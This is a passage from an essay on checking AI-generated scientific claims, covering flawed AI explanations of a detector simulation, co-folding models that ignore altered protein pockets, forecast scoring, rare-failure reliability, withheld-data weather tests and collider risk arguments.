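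All three agents noticed and reported that the separation faded with distance, which limited where their method worked, but they were wrong about why it worked. None of them calculated the share of photons in the first nanosecond, which would have revealed the mistake.

The agent that went wrong after the partly false hint shows that an agent can miss its own mistake just after correcting someone else's. The false part of the hint was that electrons have more early light. All five agents that received the hint checked this claim against their data and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measurement, the overall spread of the arrival times, and claimed that the muon's geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 ns. In its own table, the spread was 6.73 ns for muons at 10 metres, hardly different from the 6.52 ns for electrons.

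The five-step procedure, which included a step for challenging the conclusions, did not reliably prevent this kind of error. Both Gemini agents that followed it made the error. No Claude agent that followed it did, but most of those agents gave up on arrival times and counted photons instead.

#### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes checking an AI's explanation in four steps:

1. Find the AI's explanation of why its method works.
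2. Turn it into a prediction with a direction, such as "muons will have the larger spread", for nearby conditions that the AI didn't use to support its claim.
3. Look up the result for those conditions, or run one more simulation.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

This check flags four of the seven cases. It needs only the AI's own claim, so it can work for a new discovery. For the other three, Eulig recalculated the share of photons in the first nanosecond. The result shows that the muon has the sharper burst, but this second check requires someone to already know the right measurement. He designed both checks after he had identified the seven cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new cases.

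A correct explanation can also fail the check by chance. At 25 metres there is so little light that even the good measurement put the two particles in the wrong order in 11 of 26 runs. A correct explanation would therefore have failed there about 40% of the time. One of the four flagged cases seems to have been partly due to chance. A Gemini agent said that muons have the larger spread, which was false in its single run at 25 metres but true in the combined runs.

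More data would help, but it may take a lot more. With about 500 events of each type at 25 metres, the good measurement gave 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, a difference smaller than one standard error. If the true difference is 0.01, reaching two standard errors would take at least 2,000 events of each type.

The study is small, with one simulation and at most five runs per model on each prompt. Eulig labelled all the runs himself, and the models are older than current frontier models. He says his results show that this failure exists, but not how common it is. He also accepts that checking results is enough when people use a method only in the conditions where they tested it. The study is most useful for the details of the failures, because anyone can recalculate them from the published data.

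### Proteins with altered binding sites

A ligand is a molecule that attaches to a protein, as most drugs do. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, and in 93.2% when it was given the pocket where the ligand binds. AutoDock Vina, a program that calculates physical forces, does so in about 60% of cases with the same information.

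AlphaFold 3's large lead over the physics-based program does not by itself show that it has learned the physics better. To test this, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit.

They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket help hold it. The team designed three altered versions of the protein, each replacing all 11 amino acids whose side groups touch the ATP, and gave the new sequences to four co-folding models. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay in place.

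| Change to the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP in the pocket, 0.2 to 2.2 Å from its measured position |
| Glycine, which has almost no side group | 42% | All keep it in essentially the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two keep it fully in the pocket, two shift it but keep it nearby |
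| Amino acids with very different properties | 0% | All keep it in the pocket |

In several predictions, atoms of the ATP overlapped with atoms of the protein, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. The team therefore repeated the test with another protein, MEK1, and a ligand from a structure that none of the models had trained on. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein. The other three models, including AlphaFold 3, placed the ligand correctly in the unaltered protein but hardly moved it, however the team altered the pocket.

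Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with known ligands. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after the team disrupted the pocket. The model's confidence score did little to identify these cases. Among complexes with a score above 80, the model placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the original protein, and 42% to 52% were still in that position after the changes.

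#### Why the models ignore the changes

The models probably give almost the same answer as before because they still receive almost the same information. Before predicting a structure, most of them search databases for proteins with similar sequences and for known structures that could serve as templates. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so changing 11 of them makes little difference to the search.

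This shortcut works very well on natural proteins. Evolution tends to preserve a useful pocket, so a protein whose relatives bind ATP probably binds ATP too. A benchmark of natural proteins can't distinguish a model that uses this pattern from one that calculates the forces.

The models responded somewhat to the changes. As Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which removes its ability to form the bonds that hold it in the pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out. Chai-1, another of the models, moved it out after the first methyl group. The team counts this as the expected response, but in their own simulation glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 may have moved it out too early. When they replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the molecule once it had three of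 these groups. The simulations predicted that one was enough to prevent binding.

#### Objections to the test

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the simulation, ATP stayed in place 42% of the time because it also touches the protein's backbone, so a model that left it there wasn't clearly wrong. The phenylalanine test is much better because the pocket has no room left for ATP.

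The comparison is also with a simulation, not an experiment. It's hard to believe that ATP would fit into a pocket full of phenylalanine, but a laboratory could make a few of the altered proteins and find out. The test is a little unfair to the models because they have to put the ligand somewhere. They could have placed it elsewhere on the protein or given it a low confidence score, but their main task is to predict where a ligand binds, not whether it does.

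A model can also be useful without passing tests like these. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier work with AlphaFold 2. When researchers checked against known complexes, its predicted structures led to misplaced ligands more often than experimental structures did. But when chemists used each kind of structure to search for new ligands, they found similar numbers of similar quality.

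The results for the altered pockets matter most to someone who wants to know what a change to the protein will do, such as a chemist asking whether a drug will still bind after a mutation in the pocket. The models' predictions were poor for this kind of question.

### Where structure prediction still fails

Few people try to trick a model with altered proteins, but natural proteins differ in how much their known relatives help a model predict their structure. A model that depends on this help should do worse on proteins whose relatives provide less of it. CASP, the blind test of structure prediction described earlier, gives some evidence on whether this happens, because it reports results by type of target.

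Structure prediction has been most successful for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the fold of a single domain (a part of a protein that folds on its own) as nearly solved. For every domain in the 2024 round, at least one entrant predicted the fold correctly. Entrants still had trouble with irregular stretches, shortened sequences, and proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

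| Type of target | Result in CASP16 |
|---|---|
| Single domains | Nearly solved |
| Antibodies and other immune proteins bound to their targets | A major failure area for deep learning |
| Position of a ligand | Often good, but worse than experiments, especially without similar known structures |
| Strength of ligand binding | Unreliable |
| RNA and DNA | Poor without similar known structures |

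CASP's organisers made the judgements on immune proteins and nucleic acids. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) call predictions of binding strength "totally unreliable", although they found that AlphaFold 3 placed ligands better than many entrants did.

Immune complexes are a good test because the usual evolutionary clue is missing. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other across related species, and a model can use this pattern to infer which parts of a protein touch. An antibody and its target don't have this shared evolutionary history, because an animal can develop a new antibody within weeks of an infection.

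Heavy reliance on relatives would explain this pattern, but these targets may also just be harder, because antibodies have flexible loops and scientists have measured far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins. The classical methods also fail badly on RNA and DNA when there are no similar structures. The altered binding sites are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the predictions often stayed the same even though the physics had changed.

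Some results from CASP also count against the idea that the models only copy. Alexander, Durairaj and colleagues (2023), in *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, describe TsaB, a bacterial protein from the 2022 round. One stretch of it forms a loop, but the same stretch forms a helix in all the other TsaB proteins the experimenters compared it with. They couldn't solve the crystal structure using those relatives, but they could using a prediction from AlphaFold's database. Sixty of the predicted structures submitted to CASP also matched the measured structure closely. But Alexander and colleagues conclude that features not seen before in an experimental structure are still a challenge.

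#### The 2026 round

CASP's organisers chose the categories for the 2026 round, CASP17, to focus on these weak areas. They added immune complexes as a separate category and asked for proteins with few known relatives, such as viral proteins.

The rankings for an international protein structure prediction contest came out at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and protein complexes overall, according to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026). The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs, and selects the best of their structures.

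A team ranks first in a category by doing better than the others, and it can still get most of the targets wrong. These rankings therefore don't show whether immune complexes are still a major failure area. EnsembleFold's design is relevant here because Xinhua's description of it emphasises more evolutionary information and better selection rather than better physics.

DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports that Geodesic Intelligence's new model, NovaAtom-Lite, succeeded on 79% of its antibody tests, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. These are the company's own figures, not CASP results, and a blind test would be more convincing. Even if a blind test confirmed the 79%, it would not show whether the model had learned how antibodies bind or had found a better shortcut.

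### Designing a test that a shortcut would fail

To test an AI's reasoning, a laboratory has to find conditions where sound reasoning and a shortcut lead to different predictions. It can do this in six steps:

1. Write down the mechanism that the AI claims. If it doesn't give one, write down what established physics says should matter.
2. List the shortcuts that could explain the AI's record so far, such as copying the most similar protein in the training data.
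3. Find a change in conditions for which the mechanism and the shortcuts predict clearly different results.
4. Seal the prediction, including its size as well as its direction.
5. Add a control, a similar change that should make no difference if the mechanism is right.
6. Take enough measurements that a correct mechanism would rarely fail by chance.

Take the earlier prediction that protein X binds protein Y, and suppose experiments have confirmed a K_D of 20 nM. The AI says that the two hold together mainly because a positively charged amino acid on X touches a negatively charged one on Y, and that this contact contributes 12 kilojoules per mole to the binding. If the laboratory replaces the positive amino acid with a neutral one, the binding should weaken according to

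new K_D / old K_D = e^(E/RT)

where E is the lost energy and RT is 2.48 kilojoules per mole at 25 °C. The ratio is about 126, so K_D should rise from 20 nM to about 2,500 nM. An AI that had copied the answer from a similar pair of proteins would probably predict little change, as the co-folding models did.

For the control, the laboratory replaces a positively charged amino acid on the far side of X, which should leave K_D close to 20 nM. It could also swap the two charges, putting the negative one on X and the positive one on Y. Either change alone should greatly weaken binding, but both together should restore much of it, and few shortcuts would lead an AI to predict that. The laboratory has to check that each altered protein still folds, since an unfolded protein won't bind, and the lost binding would look like a success for the AI.

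Listing the possible shortcuts is the hardest part, because people can only list the ones they think of. The list may include help from another program. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* relays a report in Nature that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed structures to bind five target proteins, and that about 11% of them did so in the laboratory. Some scientists suspect that results like this partly reproduce the training data. A specialised AI tool also worked out the sequence for each structure, so it may explain some of the success. To test the first explanation, the team could choose targets that have no known binders and no close relatives with known binders. To test the second, it could give the specialised tool some structures from a simpler source and compare the hit rates.

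A pass shows that the claimed mechanism holds in the new conditions, but not that the AI used that mechanism to reach its answer. For most purposes, how the AI reached its answer doesn't matter. If the charges do hold X and Y together, a chemist can rely on that. It matters more for the AI's next prediction, which may still come from a shortcut, so the next mechanism needs its own test.

The laboratory should also choose how far to move from the conditions it knows. A very small change may not expose the shortcut, while a very large one may introduce effects unrelated to the claim. If X and Y bind as predicted at 25 °C, a failure to bind at 90 °C probably means one of the proteins has unfolded, not that the AI was wrong about the charges. It is better to test at 35 °C and 45 °C first, and to rely on the mechanism only within the range where its predictions have held.

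## Events that happen once and experiments that cannot be run

A laboratory can test a binding prediction at 45 °C if it needs to. Other claims are untestable, because nobody can run the decisive experiment in time, at acceptable risk, or at all. What can replace the experiment depends on what prevents it:

| What blocks the test | Example of a claim | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens once | This epidemic will infect more than a million people | Forecasts of many other events |
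| It lies in the past | Life on Earth began in hot springs on land | Predictions about evidence nobody has examined yet |
| The result comes too late | The sea will be 80 cm higher in 2100 | Forecasts for the next few years |
| The test is itself the danger | This engineered bacterium will die out after release | Trials in a sealed greenhouse |
| The prediction changes the outcome | The city's hospitals will run out of beds by March | Separate forecasts for each possible response |

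### What one outcome can teach

Suppose an AI gives a 90% chance that an epidemic will infect more than a million people, and a rival forecaster gives 60%. If more than a million are infected, the odds that the AI's figure was the better one rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so someone who began undecided should be 60% confident in the AI. If the epidemic stays smaller, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and confidence in the AI should fall to 20%. Even if 90% is exactly right, it takes about 13 events with the same pair of forecasts, on average, to raise the odds in the AI's favour to 19 to 1.

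Comparing the AI with another forecaster is more useful than judging it alone. *On comparison of expert* (2017) points out that someone who rejects one forecaster will probably rely on another forecast, even if it's only their own intuition.

The usual way to score forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

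The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. In the example, the AI scores 0.01 and the rival 0.16 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the AI scores 0.81 and the rival 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the score averages

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Because the first term depends on the event and not on the forecaster, two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions.

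Metaculus, a forecasting website, describes a check that doesn't require a second forecaster for comparison. A forecaster who gives an event probability p, and believes it, should expect an average Brier score of p(1 − p). An AI that says 90% every time should expect 0.09. If it scores 0.21, only 75% of the events it predicted happened, so it was overconfident. However, a forecaster who says 50% about everything always gets exactly the score it expects, so this check measures honesty about uncertainty more than skill.

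#### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities and another is typically off by an amount d. The gap between their Brier scores averages d² per question, but luck moves it by about 2d × √(q(1 − q)) each time. The average gap reaches two standard errors after about

n = 16 × q(1 − q) / d²

questions. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average of q(1 − q) is 1/6. Telling the two forecasters apart then takes about 270 questions if the second is off by 10 percentage points, and about 1,070 if it is off by 5. Even then, the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

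A simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* gives similar results. It compared a perfect forecaster with others whose probabilities contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time.

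A reader commenting on *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* objected that the scores of the top 20 entrants in a real tournament were as far apart as those of the best and worst forecasters in the simulation. If skill really varies that much, fewer questions are needed to tell forecasters apart. But luck also affects scores, and the top 20 include the luckiest entrants, so their scores probably overstate the differences in skill.

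### What a probability means for a single event

A 90% chance of rain can mean that it rains on 90% of similar days. A particular epidemic happens only once, so a probability about it is easier to understand as a degree of belief. Someone who gives the epidemic a 90% chance of passing a million cases should consider 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does.

Safety engineers make a similar distinction. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates a system's aleatory probability of failure, a usually unknown fact about the system, from the epistemic probability, which reflects what an assessor can know from the evidence. An AI's 90% forecast expresses an epistemic probability. One outcome can't refute it, but a long track record can show whether its 90% forecasts come true about 90% of the time.

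Deciding which events belong in the record is difficult. Suppose a new flu virus has passed from birds to people. In this invented example, two of the 60 earlier cases led to a worldwide epidemic, or 3%. But the new virus also spreads from person to person. Only five of the earlier viruses did that, including the two that spread worldwide, so the rate among them is 40%. Both rates are correct for their reference class. The smaller class resembles the new virus more closely, but because it has only five cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 5% to 85%.

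The AI's own record has the same problem. It might be well calibrated over 500 forecasts, of which 480 concern elections and sport and 20 concern disease. The full record gives a precise estimate of its calibration in general, but 20 forecasts are too few for a precise estimate of its calibration on disease, which is what matters here. No formula determines which class of forecasts to use. A forecaster can at least choose the class before seeing the results, report the answers for two or three reasonable choices, and state more uncertainty if they differ.

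### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An AI predicts that a city's hospitals will run out of beds by March. The city closes schools and postpones operations, and the beds last. The forecast is recorded as wrong, although the warning may have been correct and very useful. A forecast that a bank will fail, on the other hand, may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. Developers who trained an AI only on whether its forecasts came true would penalise the useful warning and reward the harmful one.

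A better forecast gives a separate probability for each response, such as an 80% chance of a shortage if schools stay open and 15% if they close. The city can do only one of these, so only one of the probabilities can be checked against what happens. Comparing cities that closed their schools with cities that didn't is misleading, because the cities that closed them probably had worse outbreaks to begin with.

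If there are many similar cities, officials could choose at random which ones close their schools. The results would then test both probabilities fairly. This is acceptable only when officials don't know which choice is better. For low-stakes events, the developers can seal the forecast until the event is over so that it can't affect the outcome, but then nobody can use it to prepare.

### Failures too rare to observe

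By the rule of three, it takes about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in a million trials. At one trial a minute, day and night, that would take almost six years.

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail on no more than one 10-hour flight in a billion. At that failure rate, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing, and ten thousand copies running at once would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

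Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around this problem. The first is to track how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate from that trend. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

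The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if they sometimes share a mistake, they might fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the difference. In an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

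#### What later work has answered

Nobody has found a way to show such low failure rates by testing alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that this is very difficult. Yet scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, as *A brief update on inevitable doubt* (Strigini, 2025) points out. So engineers can apparently build very reliable systems without being able to prove beforehand how reliable they are.

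A large fleet also gathers evidence much faster than a few test vehicles. One example in Kalra and Paddock's study of driverless cars required 8.8 billion test miles, or about 400 years with 100 cars. According to a reply in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Waymo's driverless cars reached 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But developers collect most of this evidence after the cars are on public roads, and they keep changing the software while collecting it.

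Littlewood and Rushby's approach limits the chance that two programs both fail, without assuming that they fail independently. One program does the main work, and a second is simple enough that it may contain no errors at all. If the first fails once in 10,000 uses, and the second has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing any error, the chance that both fail on a given use is at most about one in 10 million. Engineers have to base the one-in-1,000 figure on a formal proof or careful inspection, not on testing. They can do this for a small program but not for a large neural network.

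Bayesian methods show how far a clean record extends into the future. For someone who started by considering every failure rate equally likely, n successes in a row give a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

that the next m uses will also succeed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses an example with 4,602 successes. These justify 99% confidence in the next 46 uses, 90% in the next 500, and 82% in the next 1,000. If a failure occurs and the programmers fix its cause, the cautious approach is to keep counting the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing.

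A more cautious assessor can end up much less confident. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that even a run of tests without failures can reduce confidence if the assessor can't rule out pessimistic explanations, such as the tests being so alike that one success made the next almost certain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four sets of assumptions about a driverless car's software. Under one, no number of further successes can restore the assessor's confidence after a single failure.

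Researchers have also tried extrapolation on language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen when far more people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tried a related method on 7,725 questions. Estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. Because both groups came from one collection, this is encouraging only for questions of the same type. Butler and Finelli's warning still applies, because a trend that holds for moderately rare failures may not hold for extremely rare ones.

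### Withheld data and the cyclone experiment

Researchers can test an AI on past events by removing them from the training data, training the AI on the rest, and asking it to predict what they removed. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used this method to test whether an AI could forecast strong storms when its training data contained only weak ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

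The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the world's weather six hours at a time, using each forecast as the starting point for the next. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. In their data, the strongest storms, Category 5, had pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa). For one version of the model, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which cut out roughly Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. For another, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether less data alone would cause a failure.

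The team trained five copies of each version and tested each copy on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm. That made 5,100 forecasts per version for each starting stage of the storms.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though generally too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, strong storms kept | About the same |
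| Strong storms removed from the whole tropics | Pressure hardly fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the Western Pacific only | As good as with complete data for 3 of 13 storms there |

The version trained without strong tropical storms never forecast pressures as low as the lowest observed. A few forecasts got down to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. When a storm was already stronger at the start of the forecast than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts stayed above 980 hPa, which would have led people to expect a moderate Category 3 storm. The output gave no indication that the forecast was unreliable.

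Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because this version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The Western Pacific result is more encouraging because the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other oceans. But strong storms outside the tropics, which were still in the training data, didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because different physical processes drive those storms. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a later study, applies the idea of learning from similar events elsewhere to Dubai's record rainfall in 2024.

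#### How newer weather models compare

The team chose FourCastNet, an older model, partly because it needed little enough computing power to train 25 times. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. One of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found physics-based models better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather.

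WeatherNext Cyclones, which its developers have run live since June 2025, seems to have improved on this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the developers' own account, reports that the model forecasts storm strength better than specialised physics-based models. The developers trained it on a database of cyclones as well as general weather data. So adding the right examples can help a lot with strong storms, but these results don't show how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Finding out would require repeating the removal experiment on the newer models.

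Withholding data is probably the best substitute for an experiment when an AI's developers can retrain it and know exactly what it was trained on. It is much less reliable for a language model, because removing every paper about an epidemic still leaves later papers that mention its effects. Nobody knows how life began, so there is no answer to withhold. Geologists can still test an AI blind by having it predict what they will find in rocks they haven't analysed, although the findings may fit several theories.

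### Intermediate steps, small trials and staged action

A claim about the climate in 2100 usually depends on steps that scientists can check earlier. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to predict that the volcano's dust and gases would cool the world by about half a degree Celsius, and temperatures fell by roughly that much. This supported the model's account of how quickly the air responds to less sunlight. It didn't test slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets, which matter much more by 2100.

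When each step of a theory passes its own test, people can also become too confident in the whole theory, because small chances of error add up over many steps. Even if chemists get every step in a theory of the origin of life to work, they have shown only that life could have begun that way.

Small trials can miss rare events that would happen many times at full scale. Suppose 1,000 engineered plants grow in a sealed greenhouse and none spreads its genes to a wild relative. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of plants might still do so, which would be 30,000 out of 10 million plants in the open. The greenhouse also lacks the insects, soils and weather that the plants will meet outside.

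A dangerous test can go wrong because the model used to plan it is incomplete. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, released energy equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8 million because they neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

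Simulations avoid such dangers. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would turn it towards the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy. The real Fiona stayed over the Atlantic in this part of its course. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Simulated storms like this are useful for emergency planning and for finding cases where two models disagree. They can't show that the model is right about unobserved storms, because the model produced them.

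If people have to act before they can test a claim fully, they can act in stages. A company might release an engineered plant in a greenhouse, then on an island, and then in one region, with written rules for stopping at each stage. This helps only if three conditions hold:

1. Any harm shows up before the next stage begins.
2. The harm is still reversible at that point.
3. Someone has the power to stop, and would use it.

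A bacterium that spreads unnoticed for ten years fails the first condition, and one that nobody can remove from the soil fails the second. Each stage is also less safe than it may appear. By the Bayesian formula above, someone with no other evidence can be 99% confident that the next stage will be free of failures only if it is about 1% as large as all the earlier stages combined. Few companies would expand that slowly, so staging mainly limits the damage from a failure rather than making failure unlikely.

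Staging works better for climate decisions. A city can build a sea wall high enough for 2050, with foundations strong enough to carry a taller one, and decide on the extra height when it has more data. The stronger foundations cost more at the start, but the city doesn't have to choose the wall's final height now from a forecast for 2100.

### When the argument is less reliable than its conclusion

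Physicists faced an extreme version of this problem when critics suggested that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Running the collider to find out would have been the dangerous act itself, so the case for safety had to rest on theory and astronomy. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a tiny probability from such an argument is not the probability of disaster. It is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. Then

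P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. An analysis of retractions in medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

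#### Two safety reports

One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The main reply was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have hit the Moon at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Physicists used this to estimate that the risk was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed.

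The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to discuss them would live on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They corrected for this partly by using a model of when planets form, and calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

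The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider had a stronger structure, in which each argument covered a failure of the ones before it. It argued first that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate, and second that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays should already have made similar charged black holes, and the Earth would have stopped them and survived. If both arguments failed, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The arguments all rely on some of the same physics, however, so they are not fully independent.

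#### How large the remaining risk is

The formula is hard to dispute, but the result depends mostly on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. Ord and colleagues calculate that if the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

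There is a reasonable case that it is lower. Most mistakes in a 30-step calculation would change the estimate without making disaster likely, and the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found turned out not to involve any danger. But this case depends on a judgement about which kinds of mistake are likely, and it doesn't justify some of the tiny figures people have given. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is vastly smaller than the chance of an error in the reasoning.

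Some critics worry that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that decision-makers often have to use rough expert probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

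The same calculation applies to an AI that gives a one-in-a-billion chance that an engineered bacterium will spread. Suppose 3,000 of its earlier safety arguments have all proved sound, and that this record carries over to the new one. By the rule of three, the chance that the new argument is flawed could still be as high as one in 1,000. If a flaw would leave a 1% chance of spread, the risk could be one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the AI's figure. More checks of the same kind would reduce the risk slowly. Making the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature would probably be quicker. If that safeguard fails one time in 1,000, independently of any flaw in the argument, the risk falls to about one in 100 million.

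## Whether a good record justifies trust in untestable claims

Suppose an AI has predicted how thousands of compounds affect human cells over three days. A laboratory drew 100 of the predictions at random and tested them, and all 100 were right. The AI also says that one of the compounds is safe for people to take for thirty years. The company that wants to sell the compound can't wait that long to find out, so it argues like this:

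1. The AI has been right wherever anyone has tested it.
2. The claim about thirty years comes from the same AI.
3. The AI is as reliable on claims that nobody can test as on claims that people can test.
4. So the compound is probably safe for thirty years.

People often leave out step 3, but the argument depends on it. Without it, the company could make the same argument for an AI that knew everything about the first three days and nothing about the years after. The random draw takes the place of step 3 for the untested three-day predictions, because it could have picked any of them, but not for the claim about thirty years, which it could never have picked.

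### How Galileo justified the telescope

When Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter in 1610, he saw points of light near the planet that he believed were moons, but he had to show that the telescope itself hadn't produced them. According to Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, he did this by first pointing the telescope at distant buildings, where anyone could walk closer and check the details. After that, nobody worried that the telescope might fail on buildings in London.

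The sky was a harder case, because many scholars thought the heavens were unchanging and unlike anything on Earth. Galileo showed that ordinary people with a telescope could see details that only people with the sharpest eyesight could see without one. He also listed changes in the heavens and gave telescopes to other observers, whose reports increasingly agreed.

Kitcher (2001), in *Real Realism*, turns this history into a general argument for believing in things nobody can observe directly. Its two premises are that the method gives correct answers up to the blurry limit of what people can check, and that the usual reasons for expecting it to fail beyond that limit are mistaken. Magnus thinks a sceptic can fairly ask for a third premise, a positive reason to expect the method to keep working. Such a reason is easy to find for a telescope, because its tube and glass are the same wherever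 it points.

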